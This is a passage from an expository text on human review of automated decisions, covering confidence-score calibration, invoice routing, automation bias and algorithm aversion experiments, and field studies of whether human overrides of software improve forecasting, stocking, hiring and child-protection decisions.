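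Even a calibrated score can mislead about a single invoice. *Learning from Accountants* explains that a score of 90% is supposed to mean the prediction would be right in nine out of ten comparable cases, but invoices differ in many ways and there is no definite way to decide which ones are comparable.

Suppose 1,000 invoices score 95%. Of these, 800 come from regular vendors, and the software gets 784 of them right, or 98%. The other 200 come from new vendors, and it gets 166 right, or 83%. In total it gets 950 right, so the score passes the test. But if reviewers catch half of all errors, the threshold is 92.5%, and none of the invoices goes to a person. Reviewing the 200 from new vendors would have cost $300 and saved $680 on average. Reviewing the other 800 would have cost $1,200 and saved $320.

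The standard ways to correct confidence scores are Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve that converts raw scores into probabilities, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising series of steps instead. Both can correct a system that is overconfident in general, but they can't separate two invoices with the same raw score, because those invoices also get the same corrected score.

A company can check calibration separately for new vendors, large sums or unusual properties, and set a different threshold where the results differ. It can't do this for every combination, because the groups soon become too small to measure reliably. A group of 20 audited invoices from new vendors could easily contain one error or six by chance.

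### Routing each field separately

An invoice needs several codes, so the company also has to decide which score to compare with the threshold. Suppose the vendor, the property and the ledger account each have a 97% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or 91.3%, so the invoice falls below a threshold of 92.5% even though each field passes it.

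The Census Bureau's older system sent both the industry code and the occupation code to a clerk if either scored below 88%. It could code 54% of industries and 43% of occupations, but both for only 28% of people. The language model codes both for 52%, which saves clerks about 500,000 cases a year. It predicts the two codes together and uses what a person wrote about one to help predict the other. For example, the word "hospital" in the employer's name makes a healthcare occupation more likely.

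According to *Learning from Accountants*, PredictAP recently introduced automatic routing of invoices based on separate confidence scores for the vendor, the property and the ledger account. A reviewer can then go straight to the doubtful field. Review takes less time, which justifies a higher threshold under the referral rule. Errors are also more serious in some fields than in others. A wrong vendor may mean paying the wrong firm, while a wrong ledger account may only mean recording a repair as maintenance.

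The fields are not independent, though. The right ledger account can depend on the vendor or the property, and a reviewer who finds that the vendor is wrong may have to redo the whole invoice. A low score for the vendor is therefore a reason to check the other fields too, even if their scores are high.

### Wrong recommendations with high scores

The main objection to referral is that reviewers see the mistakes the machine makes with low confidence but never those it makes with high confidence. If the machine gets an invoice wrong with a score of 99%, the mistake enters the books without review, and the machine will probably repeat it on similar invoices.

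Even exact matching can produce such errors. Statistics Sweden also coded library loans, which determined how much each author received from a public fund. Because a wrong code could affect an author's payment, the office meant to include only unambiguous authors and titles in the dictionary. The dictionary grew from 6,900 entries to 65,000, and the share of loans coded by computer rose from 33% to 80%. Evaluation studies then found that some entries were wrong. A wrong entry would misdirect the credit every time somebody borrowed the book, and no clerk would see the error, because the computer had found a match. The office replaced the dictionary with a revised one of 35,000 entries, and the share coded by computer fell to about 68%.

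Referral can still be the best policy available. In the running example, suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 invoices fall below the threshold, including 450 of the 600 wrong ones, and reviewers catch half of the errors they see. At $1.50 a review and $40 an error, the monthly costs are:

| Policy | Reviews | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 600 | $24,000 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 300 | $27,000 |
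| Review the 3,000 with low scores | 3,000 | 375 | $19,500 |

Referring some invoices to reviewers costs less than reviewing none, and reviewing all of them costs the most. But with referral, 150 of the 375 remaining errors are in the 7,000 invoices that no reviewer opened. The override log doesn't record these errors, so it would look the same if there were 500 of them.

The usual response is to review a random sample of high-scoring cases. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in Measure's account, holds back a sample of cases and continually reassesses the software on it. For the company, the audit sample would come from the 7,000 invoices above the threshold. If a coder decides 350 of them afresh, about seven or eight should turn out to be wrong, which gives an estimated error rate of 2.1%, give or take 1.5 percentage points. Checking the sample corrects very few of the 150 errors, but it would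 show if the scores had become badly unreliable.

Lynda Laughlin of the Census Bureau stressed that agencies need to know where errors concentrate as well as the total error rate (Gerard, 2026, *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI*). Random review is slow to find small concentrations. If the software miscodes every invoice from a vendor that sends 40 a month, a 5% sample has an 87% chance of including one in the first month. For a vendor that sends ten, the chance is 40%, though it reaches 99.8% over a year. The company can find these errors sooner by sampling new vendors and large payments more heavily, as long as it weights the results when it estimates the overall error rate. When the sample turns up an error, the coder should also look for similar invoices.

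## Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations, from the 1990s

The referral example above assumed that reviewers catch half of the errors they see. The census studies measured catch rates but did little to explain them. Psychologists began looking for the causes in the 1990s, when pilots were handing more of their work to automated aids.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, divides automation bias into two kinds of error. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An invoice clerk can make both on one screen by approving a wrong ledger account that the software proposed and overlooking a wrong property code that it didn't highlight. The EU's AI Act now mentions automation bias explicitly, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss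 in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

### The 1999 flight-simulator experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people would miss the same problems without a machine to help them. In their experiment, published in 1999, 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and other buttons when gauges moved into the red. There were 100 such events over eight flights of about eight minutes each.

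Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. The aid failed to announce 6 of the events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The table shows the average number of correct responses that Skitka reported.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
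|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 (59%) | 5.8 (97%) |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 (35%) | 6.0 (no instruction to follow) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

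Yet the students with the aid did better overall, because it was usually right. On these figures, it would have had to fail on about one event in five to stop helping, assuming the students still trusted it as much. The experiment is therefore a poor argument for removing the aid, but it does show that people working with a machine can do much worse on the cases it gets wrong than similar people working alone.

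Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire. Almost all of them shut down an engine, though they wrote afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

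Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to remember expected signs that had not been present. An auditor who asks a clerk why they approved an invoice last month could likewise get a sincere but false answer.

### How attention and workload produce the effect

The students may have made errors because they felt less responsible for the task. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. The correlation was 0.66 for commission errors and 0.44 for omission errors, although only 39 students contributed to these figures. Skitka compared this to the way people slack off when they share a job with others. Blind faith in the aid doesn't explain the errors, because students guessed on average that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time.

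*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes people's acceptance of wrong recommendations mainly to how they divide their attention. Someone with several things to do has to divide their attention, and it is sensible to give less of it to a machine that is nearly always right. Most unchecked outputs turn out to be fine, so the person checks a little less the next time. A visible failure can reverse the habit, but a reliable machine seldom fails. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experts as well as novices. They also noted that people sometimes look at the evidence against the machine's advice without taking it in, so a record that a clerk opened an invoice doesn't prove that the clerk took it in.

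*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that most research ties automation bias to doing several tasks at once, but that it also appears when people have only one task and the machine's output is hard to verify. Alberdi objected in 2009 to calling all automation bias "over-reliance". The word suggests that a person trusts too much, and the usual response is training or a change of procedure, which doesn't address every cause.

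Invoice clerks find the habit hard to break because they may not discover a wrong ledger account until months later, if ever. Better software could make them even less attentive by making errors rarer. If the company halved the software's errors to 300 but clerks caught only 30% of them instead of 50%, 210 errors would remain after review instead of 150.

### Algorithm aversion, the opposite failure

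Reviewers can also trust a machine too little, which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called algorithm aversion in 2015. In their forecasting experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. Beck and colleagues note in their survey of later work that task difficulty and a person's knowledge of AI influence whether that person trusts a machine too much or too little.

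In the back office, aversion leads to false corrections, which add up quickly because most recommendations are right. In the running example, changing 1% of the 9,400 correct invoices introduces 94 errors. To make up for that, reviewers would have to catch 94 more of the 600 wrong invoices, raising their catch rate by almost 16 percentage points. A remedy for automation bias that simply makes people more suspicious can easily do more harm than good.

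### Checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues tested both failures on a task much like checking invoices. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Each table had a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI" above it, and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled which were wrong and how. Specialists had already established the right answers.

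For each worker, the first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether first impressions lasted. The other seven figures, four wrong and three correct, were the same for everyone, and only these counted towards the results. The researchers also varied at random whether workers who rejected a figure had to type in the correct one, and whether the most accurate tenth of workers would earn a bonus.

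Workers who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections. They missed more of the wrong figures but also wrongly corrected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other workers, and this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the time they took.

A company can't drop the requirement, because somebody has to find the right code. Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge the suggestions and others correct the rejected ones, but that may not be worthwhile in an ordinary office. More than half of the figures that counted in the experiment were wrong, compared with only 6% of the invoices in the running example. When most recommendations are right, preventing false corrections matters more, so making an override slightly laborious could improve overall accuracy. It would also make the override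 log a worse guide to the software's errors. Requiring reviewers to enter a reason for each override probably has the same effect, which is a drawback of COSO's advice to record one.

The kind of error mattered far more than any of the experimental changes. Workers caught 82% of mistyped or invented numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the definitions, even though the definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen. One table's suggestion was right, but recognizing this required understanding two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Clerks may similarly spot a misread total but miss that the company's rules treat a repair as an improvement to the building.

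Attitudes to AI also predicted performance. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the workers a week earlier, without telling them that the two tasks were connected. Those who liked AI and automation missed more errors and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time. Sceptics made more false corrections in the unadjusted figures but were more accurate overall. Suspicion helps most when errors are common, so their advantage could shrink or vanish in an office where 94% of recommendations are right. It would therefore be premature to choose reviewers for their dislike of AI.

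Whether the first three figures were right or wrong had no measurable effect on workers' accuracy on the remaining seven. This is some evidence against the idea that seeing a few errors makes reviewers vigilant, though nobody told the workers which of the early figures were wrong.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment that gave professionals biased advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work. The applicants also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

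The researchers trained software on the results to predict who would do well. One version, which they called generic, used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. The other, which they called fair, left out both.

They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between two applicants, 12 times each. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who did more sums or repaid more of the loan. Those with AI saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for every characteristic, so users of the generic version could see that it marked women down for being women. The researchers had also warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

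The professionals made little use of either version of the AI, and they were no more likely to follow the fair version than the generic one. Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), gives the average results of their choices.

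| | Bankers: points repaid | Recruiters: sums completed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Chosen with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic AI's own recommendations | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Chosen with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI's own recommendations | 114.9 | 61.2 |

The professionals without AI did no better than random choice, and access to AI didn't improve their results. The rows for the AI's own recommendations probably overstate its performance, since the software had been trained on the same applicants' results.

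But the generic AI changed who got chosen. The professionals favoured women over men without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair version, and favoured men with the generic version. The generic version also made them less likely to choose Italians. Their own preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it.

Gaudeul and colleagues call the result algorithm aversion. The term describes how seldom people took the AI's advice, but it doesn't account for the discrimination they picked up from it. People who rejected nearly half of the AI's recommendations in this experiment still passed on some of its bias. A bank with a similar override rate therefore couldn't assume that its staff were exercising independent judgement. It would have to compare their final decisions for men and women.

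### Training, reminders and a second person

Skitka's report also describes a test of remedies on the same simulator with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. Some were told they could check the aid's instructions, some were told they must, and some were also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

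Students who learned about the two errors followed 2.59 of the 6 wrong instructions on average. Those told only that they could check followed 3.84, and those told that they must check followed 3.31. The training took little effort and cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instruction that students could check. It did not reduce omission errors, and the researchers tested the students straight after the lesson, when any effect should be strongest.

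Neither the "Verify" message nor the order to check had a reliable effect. Adding a second person didn't help either, even though both members of each pair were responsible for watching the instruments. The second person also had multiplication problems to do, perhaps much like a manager who countersigns invoices between other tasks. A company that adds another approver to look at the same recommendation may not be adding much of a check.

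### Accountability and pay

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in the study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. The finding therefore gives an employer little idea of how to produce the feeling.

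A bonus didn't help in the emissions experiment. Workers were paid £1.95, and only the best tenth could earn another £0.75. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed too hard to win, or that the workers were already doing their best. The last explanation fits the errors of definition, since a bonus doesn't teach workers what counts as an indirect emission.

### Explanations

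Explanations meant to help reviewers notice a machine's errors can make them more likely to accept its advice, whether it is right or wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), in which people judged the sentiment of reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test. They received advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

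In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the fuller display likewise made people follow the advice more often. In the experiment with recruiters and bankers, everyone who had AI also saw explanations, so it can't show what explanations add. It does show that an explanation can reveal a serious fault without much effect. Users of the generic version could see the grades for gender and nationality, yet they rated its fairness and accuracy as highly as users of the other version rated theirs.

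A reason is probably most useful when it makes checking quicker. If the software points to the line on the plumber's bill that says "new boiler", the clerk can look at it in a second or two. A fluent explanation of why the work counts as maintenance gives the clerk another claim to assess, and it may be just as convincing when the code is wrong.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) instead recommends giving decision-makers clearer guidelines on when to override, and data on their own performance and biases. Professionals asked for such guidance in interviews, but the experiment tested neither measure.

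### Deciding first, and the time it takes

Workers who took longer over the emissions tables were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also made more false corrections. Workers set their own pace, so the slower ones may simply have been more careful. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones, so a company can't rely on long pauses to identify wrong recommendations.

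Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases experts abandoned a right answer for a wrong one from the AI. The time limit didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, given how often Swedish coders changed their own codes after three weeks.

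Recording a person's answer before showing the machine's makes its influence measurable. For amounts, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (machine's answer − first answer)

Suppose a claims handler values a repair at $1,000, sees the software propose $2,000, and settles on $1,500. The handler moved $500 of the $1,000 difference, so the weight given to the software's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the handler ignored the software, and 1 means the handler adopted its figure. Rosbach and colleagues point out that a weight of about 0.5 is generally sensible when the advice is well meant and independent of the first answer. The concern is a handler who gives good and bad advice the same weight, which a company can detect only by comparing the handler's final amounts with the correct ones.

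Deciding first can also reduce the errors. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 online participants who chose substitute ingredients to lower the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Taken together, people using these designs followed wrong advice less often than those using ordinary displays with explanations, but still followed some of it. People liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. Choosing ingredients once for a researcher is very different from coding invoices every day, and clerks who find the extra step tiresome might enter a careless first answer just to see the software's.

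The cost of deciding first is easier to estimate. In the running example, reviewers see 3,000 invoices each month and catch half of the 450 errors among them. If coding an invoice without help takes 120 seconds instead of 45, and the cost rises in proportion, each review costs $4.00 instead of $1.50, which adds $7,500 a month. At $40 an error, reviewers would have to catch about 188 more errors to cover that, raising the catch rate from 50% to 92%. None of these experiments suggests such a large gain. At $400 an error, they would have to catch only 19 more, raising the rate to about 54%.

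## Whether overriding the machine improves decisions, from the 2000s

Reviewers can catch many errors and still leave an organisation worse off than if it had followed the software. Suppose the clerks in the running example review all 10,000 invoices and correct 300 of the 600 wrong ones, but also change 4% of the 9,400 that were right. They add 376 new errors to the 300 they left uncorrected, so 676 invoices end up wrong, compared with 600 if nobody had reviewed them. To find out whether overrides help, researchers must compare the final decisions with what the software would have decided alone. This is easiest in work where the right answer eventually becomes known, such as forecasting sales.

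### Adjusted demand forecasts

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. At each company, software forecast demand from past sales, and planners could then raise or lower the forecast. The researchers collected more than 60,000 forecasts and found that planners changed 75% of them on average, and 91% at the food company. The drug company's managers spent about 80 person-hours a month in forecast review meetings.

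The researchers measured accuracy by the average gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales. If the software forecasts 600 units, a planner raises this to 650 and the company sells 580, the error grows from 3.4% to 12.1%.

Outside the retailer, adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from large adjustments and from downward ones. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that small adjustments often made forecasts worse. More than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin calculated that if these three companies had banned only upward adjustments, the improvement would have been over 20 points. They chose that rule after seeing the results, so a company that adopted it should expect a smaller improvement. They also thought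 a ban unrealistic, because planners often know about a coming promotion that isn't in the software's data.

The researchers think size matters because planners need courage to make a large change. Senior managers will notice if it goes wrong, so planners make one only when they have good information. Planners often make small changes just to show that they have done something. For upward changes, the researchers blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing.

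At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But its planners were choosing a stock level high enough that the shops would rarely run out, rather than predicting the most likely sales, so they might deliberately raise a forecast of 500 to 550. Measured against actual sales, a sensible decision of this kind counts as an error. The planners may still have been wrong, since they had never worked out how much extra stock was worth holding.

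### Merchants who kept products on the shelf

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, measured how overrides affected profit at a car parts retailer. The retailer's software flagged products for removal from stores, and merchants could keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. Comparing each product's profit between the two groups of stores shows how much the merchants' decisions raised or lowered it.

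The merchants overrode the software 71% of the time, and their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. Overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, suggest that merchants have a greater advantage when the software has little sales history to learn from.

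Jen Choi, Ewelina Forker and colleagues also studied stocking decisions at a car parts retailer and summarise their results in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. Managers overrode the software in about 48% of decisions. They probably shouldn't have in 38% of all decisions, or roughly four in five overrides. Their judgement was more useful for new products and those with volatile demand.

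Some of the bad overrides had more to do with who owned the store than with judging demand. The retailer supplied both its own stores and independent ones. The managers said independent owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the software as a sales ploy. When managers overrode a recommendation, they reduced the stock 7% of the time for the retailer's own stores and 37% of the time for independent ones, where they often left out parts that would probably have sold.

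### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for routine service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. Applicants took an online test, and software graded them green, yellow or red according to how well people with similar answers had done in the job. Managers saw the grade but could hire whomever they preferred. Half of the new workers left within about 99 days, after weeks of paid training, so the researchers used length of employment as their main measure of a good hire. Introducing the test increased the length of employment by about 25%.

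Hoffman and colleagues then asked whether managers did better or worse when they overruled the test. For each person hired, they counted one exception for every applicant with a better grade who went unhired, then divided the total by the most exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and the manager hires four greens and one yellow. Six greens are left, so the yellow hire counts as six exceptions. Hiring five yellows would have produced the maximum of 50, so the exception rate is 12%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

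Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. The comparison is between managers at the same location with similar applicants, but the firms did not assign managers at random. The data also did not record job offers, so if every green applicant had turned a job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely.

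They also checked individual exceptions by looking at applicants whom managers passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens and yellows who had been passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than the reds. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer, and that estimate was too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. In the firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers were choosing people who worked faster but left sooner.

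The firms could reasonably have limited exceptions, at least for managers who made many. Hoffman and colleagues warn that the finding may not apply to skilled work, where an interview can reveal more. The recruiters in the study also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

### Child protection: faulty scores and a field experiment

Overrides look better in child protection. In work first published in 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a hotline for reports of suspected abuse or neglect. Software gave each report a risk score, and a call screener decided whether to send an investigator. Some scores were wrong because a technical fault had fed the software wrong inputs, and screeners were more likely to override those scores. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded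 by Human Knowledge*, treat this as evidence that people can make up for defects in software.

Screeners also know what the caller has alleged, so they can notice when a score makes no sense. The finding shows that they could tell some bad scores from good ones, but not whether their decisions were better for the children overall.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) measured what happened to children after social workers decided which reports about them to investigate. In an American county, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to make these decisions. For a randomly chosen set of families, a team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The teams looked it up in at least 73% of decisions.

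Children whose cases came with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of reports overall. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score drew their attention to information it left out, such as a recent change in the household. They may also have considered whether a visit would help, since the score measured only risk and another investigation does not always do much to reduce it.

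The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that did not. For legal and practical reasons, it could not include a group in which the software decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that the software alone would probably have done worse than the teams did with it, but this estimate relies on statistical modelling, so it is weaker evidence than the fall in admissions. The car parts experiment compared merchants' overrides with the software alone, but did not test how the merchants would have done without the software.

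### What separates good overrides from bad ones

The merchants did best with new products, and the child protection teams gained most from the score in complicated cases. In both, people probably had information that the software lacked. Chen and colleagues describe the simplest version of this in a mathematical model, where a person sets an upper limit on the software's decision:

final decision = the smaller of the software's figure and the person's limit

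In one example, software recommends charging $5.10 for a gallon of fuel. The station's manager caps the price at $5.00 because a station around the corner charges $4.80. In the model, such a cap usually adds nothing if the software keeps improving as it gets more data. The cap can help if the software doesn't account for competitors, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or learns from corrupted data.

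An invoice clerk who has phoned the plumber may know that "heating work" meant a new boiler. A clerk who has only the same bill as the software has less basis for overriding it, particularly when the software has processed thousands of bills from that vendor. This suggests that a company can improve overrides by giving reviewers information from outside the system, such as the work order or a contact at the property.

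Extra information doesn't help if the reviewer has another motive for the override. The managers who cut stock for independent stores were accommodating the owners. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in forecast meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then accept the later ones with little scrutiny once they feel they have justified the meeting.

You can't tell from an override rate whether reviewers acted on these motives or on good judgement. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, managers make more exceptions when they are better informed or more biased. The researchers could tell which mattered more only by looking at how long the workers stayed. A company can similarly record a reason for each override and compare the results by reason. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies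 the pair observed did so effectively.

Reviewers also need to see how their decisions turn out. A planner can compare every forecast with actual sales, but a hiring manager never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical result by de Véricourt and Gurkan, which shows that even a perfectly rational person may never learn how accurate the machine is, and may keep overruling it indefinitely, if they see the outcome only if they choose to act. A fraud analyst who closes an alert has much the same problem, as does an invoice clerk who isn't told the results of the audit sample.

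### Comparisons across many studies

Reviews have found that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that reported results for people alone, the algorithm alone and the two together. The combination did best in only 16 of them.

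In a 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, people and software together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. This is a demanding comparison, because if people get 70% of cases right, the software gets 90% and the two together get 85%, the combination does worse than the software alone even though it does much better than people alone. The results are also a baseline from 2024, and the models that companies use have improved considerably since then.

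Newer field studies mostly find benefits from combining human and machine, but few compare the combination with the machine alone. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) does, using 58,765 vacancies at Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters could look at a list of candidates recommended by software before searching for more, or skip the list. Those who looked at the list and then searched produced a fairer selection of men and women than either the software's list or recruiters' searches without it. But recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to how hard the vacancy seemed, and the portal has no record of who got the jobs. The study therefore can't show whether the combination found better workers.

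### Accountants using AI

Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied work much closer to invoice coding. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms whose accounting software used generative AI. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't, and closed the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. They spent less time entering data and more time talking to clients and checking quality.

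The records also became more detailed, with 12% more distinct accounts in use. For example, a firm might record bonuses and benefits separately instead of putting all staff costs under payroll. This detail makes the records more informative only if the costs are assigned to the right accounts.

Accountants and firms had chosen whether to use AI, so those that adopted it may already have been better organised. Choi and Xie therefore ran a pilot experiment and assigned AI assistance at random. According to the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), participants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. This is better evidence of a benefit, though it does not show whether the accountants improved on the AI's suggestions.

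Experience seems to affect whether reviewers step in when the machine is unsure. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports that senior accountants intervened when the software's confidence was low, while junior staff were more likely to accept its answer even when it was flagged as uncertain. However, MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* quotes a finding that accountants in general still tended to follow the AI's suggestions for uncertain transactions. Referring low-confidence invoices to junior staff may therefore bring little benefit.

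Software can't yet replace the accountant in longer tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) tested nine leading models on accounting work in July 2026. No model completed more than 21.5% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, or more than 2.6% all eight times. Choosing an account for one transaction is far easier, and newer models should do better on both. For now, the case for letting software decide alone is much stronger for single entries than for a whole month's accounts.

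### Changing the recommendation to fit the override

If reviewers keep overriding the same kind of recommendation, a company can change it. Sun and colleagues did this in Alibaba's warehouses, in a 2022 study that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe. Software recommended a box size for each order but did not account for goods that fold or compress, so workers could fit some orders into smaller boxes. They also switched to larger boxes, perhaps because these were easier to pack.

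The researchers predicted which recommendations workers were likely to reject and changed the recommended box size for orders with more than a 50% chance of an override. This reduced overrides by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The time saved matters more than the drop in overrides, since a company could eliminate overrides by recommending whatever its workers would have done.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet provide a general theory. They assume that a person follows the software's plan with probability θ at each step, and otherwise does what they would have done without it:

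actual behaviour = θ × recommended plan + (1 − θ) × usual practice

For a single decision, the best recommendation is the same however often people follow it (θ). If the advice is better than usual practice, following it half the time is still an improvement. But when one decision leads to another, a plan that is best if people follow all of it can be harmful if they follow only part.

Suppose software finds invoices that may contain an overcharge. Clerks usually pay such invoices at once, which costs the company an average of $10 each in overpayments. The software recommends holding the invoice and then chasing the vendor for an explanation. If the clerk does both, the average cost is $4, mostly in staff time. If the clerk holds the invoice but never chases the vendor, which is what happens without a reminder, late charges and lost discounts bring the cost to $30.

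If clerks follow each step 70% of the time, a held invoice costs an average of

0.7 × $4 + 0.3 × $30 = $11.80

They hold 70% of the invoices and pay the other 30% at once, so the average over all of them is

0.7 × $11.80 + 0.3 × $10 = $11.26

The company would have done better without the software. The same calculation for other values of θ gives:

| Chance that a clerk follows each step (θ) | Average cost if the software recommends holding and chasing | Average cost if it recommends paying at once |
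|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4.00 | $10.00 |
| 90% | $6.94 | $10.00 |
| 80% | $9.36 | $10.00 |
| 70% | $11.26 | $10.00 |
| 50% | $13.50 | $10.00 |

The software should recommend holding and chasing only when θ is above about 77%. Below that, it should recommend paying at once, even though holding and chasing would be cheaper if clerks did it properly. Anyone who tested the software assuming full compliance would have predicted a saving of $6 an invoice.

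In the model, every override is random, but real clerks may skip chasing a vendor only when they know it will reply anyway. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also give examples in which mixing the two plans works better than using either alone. The company might do better still by having the software send the vendor a reminder, so that clerks can't forget to.

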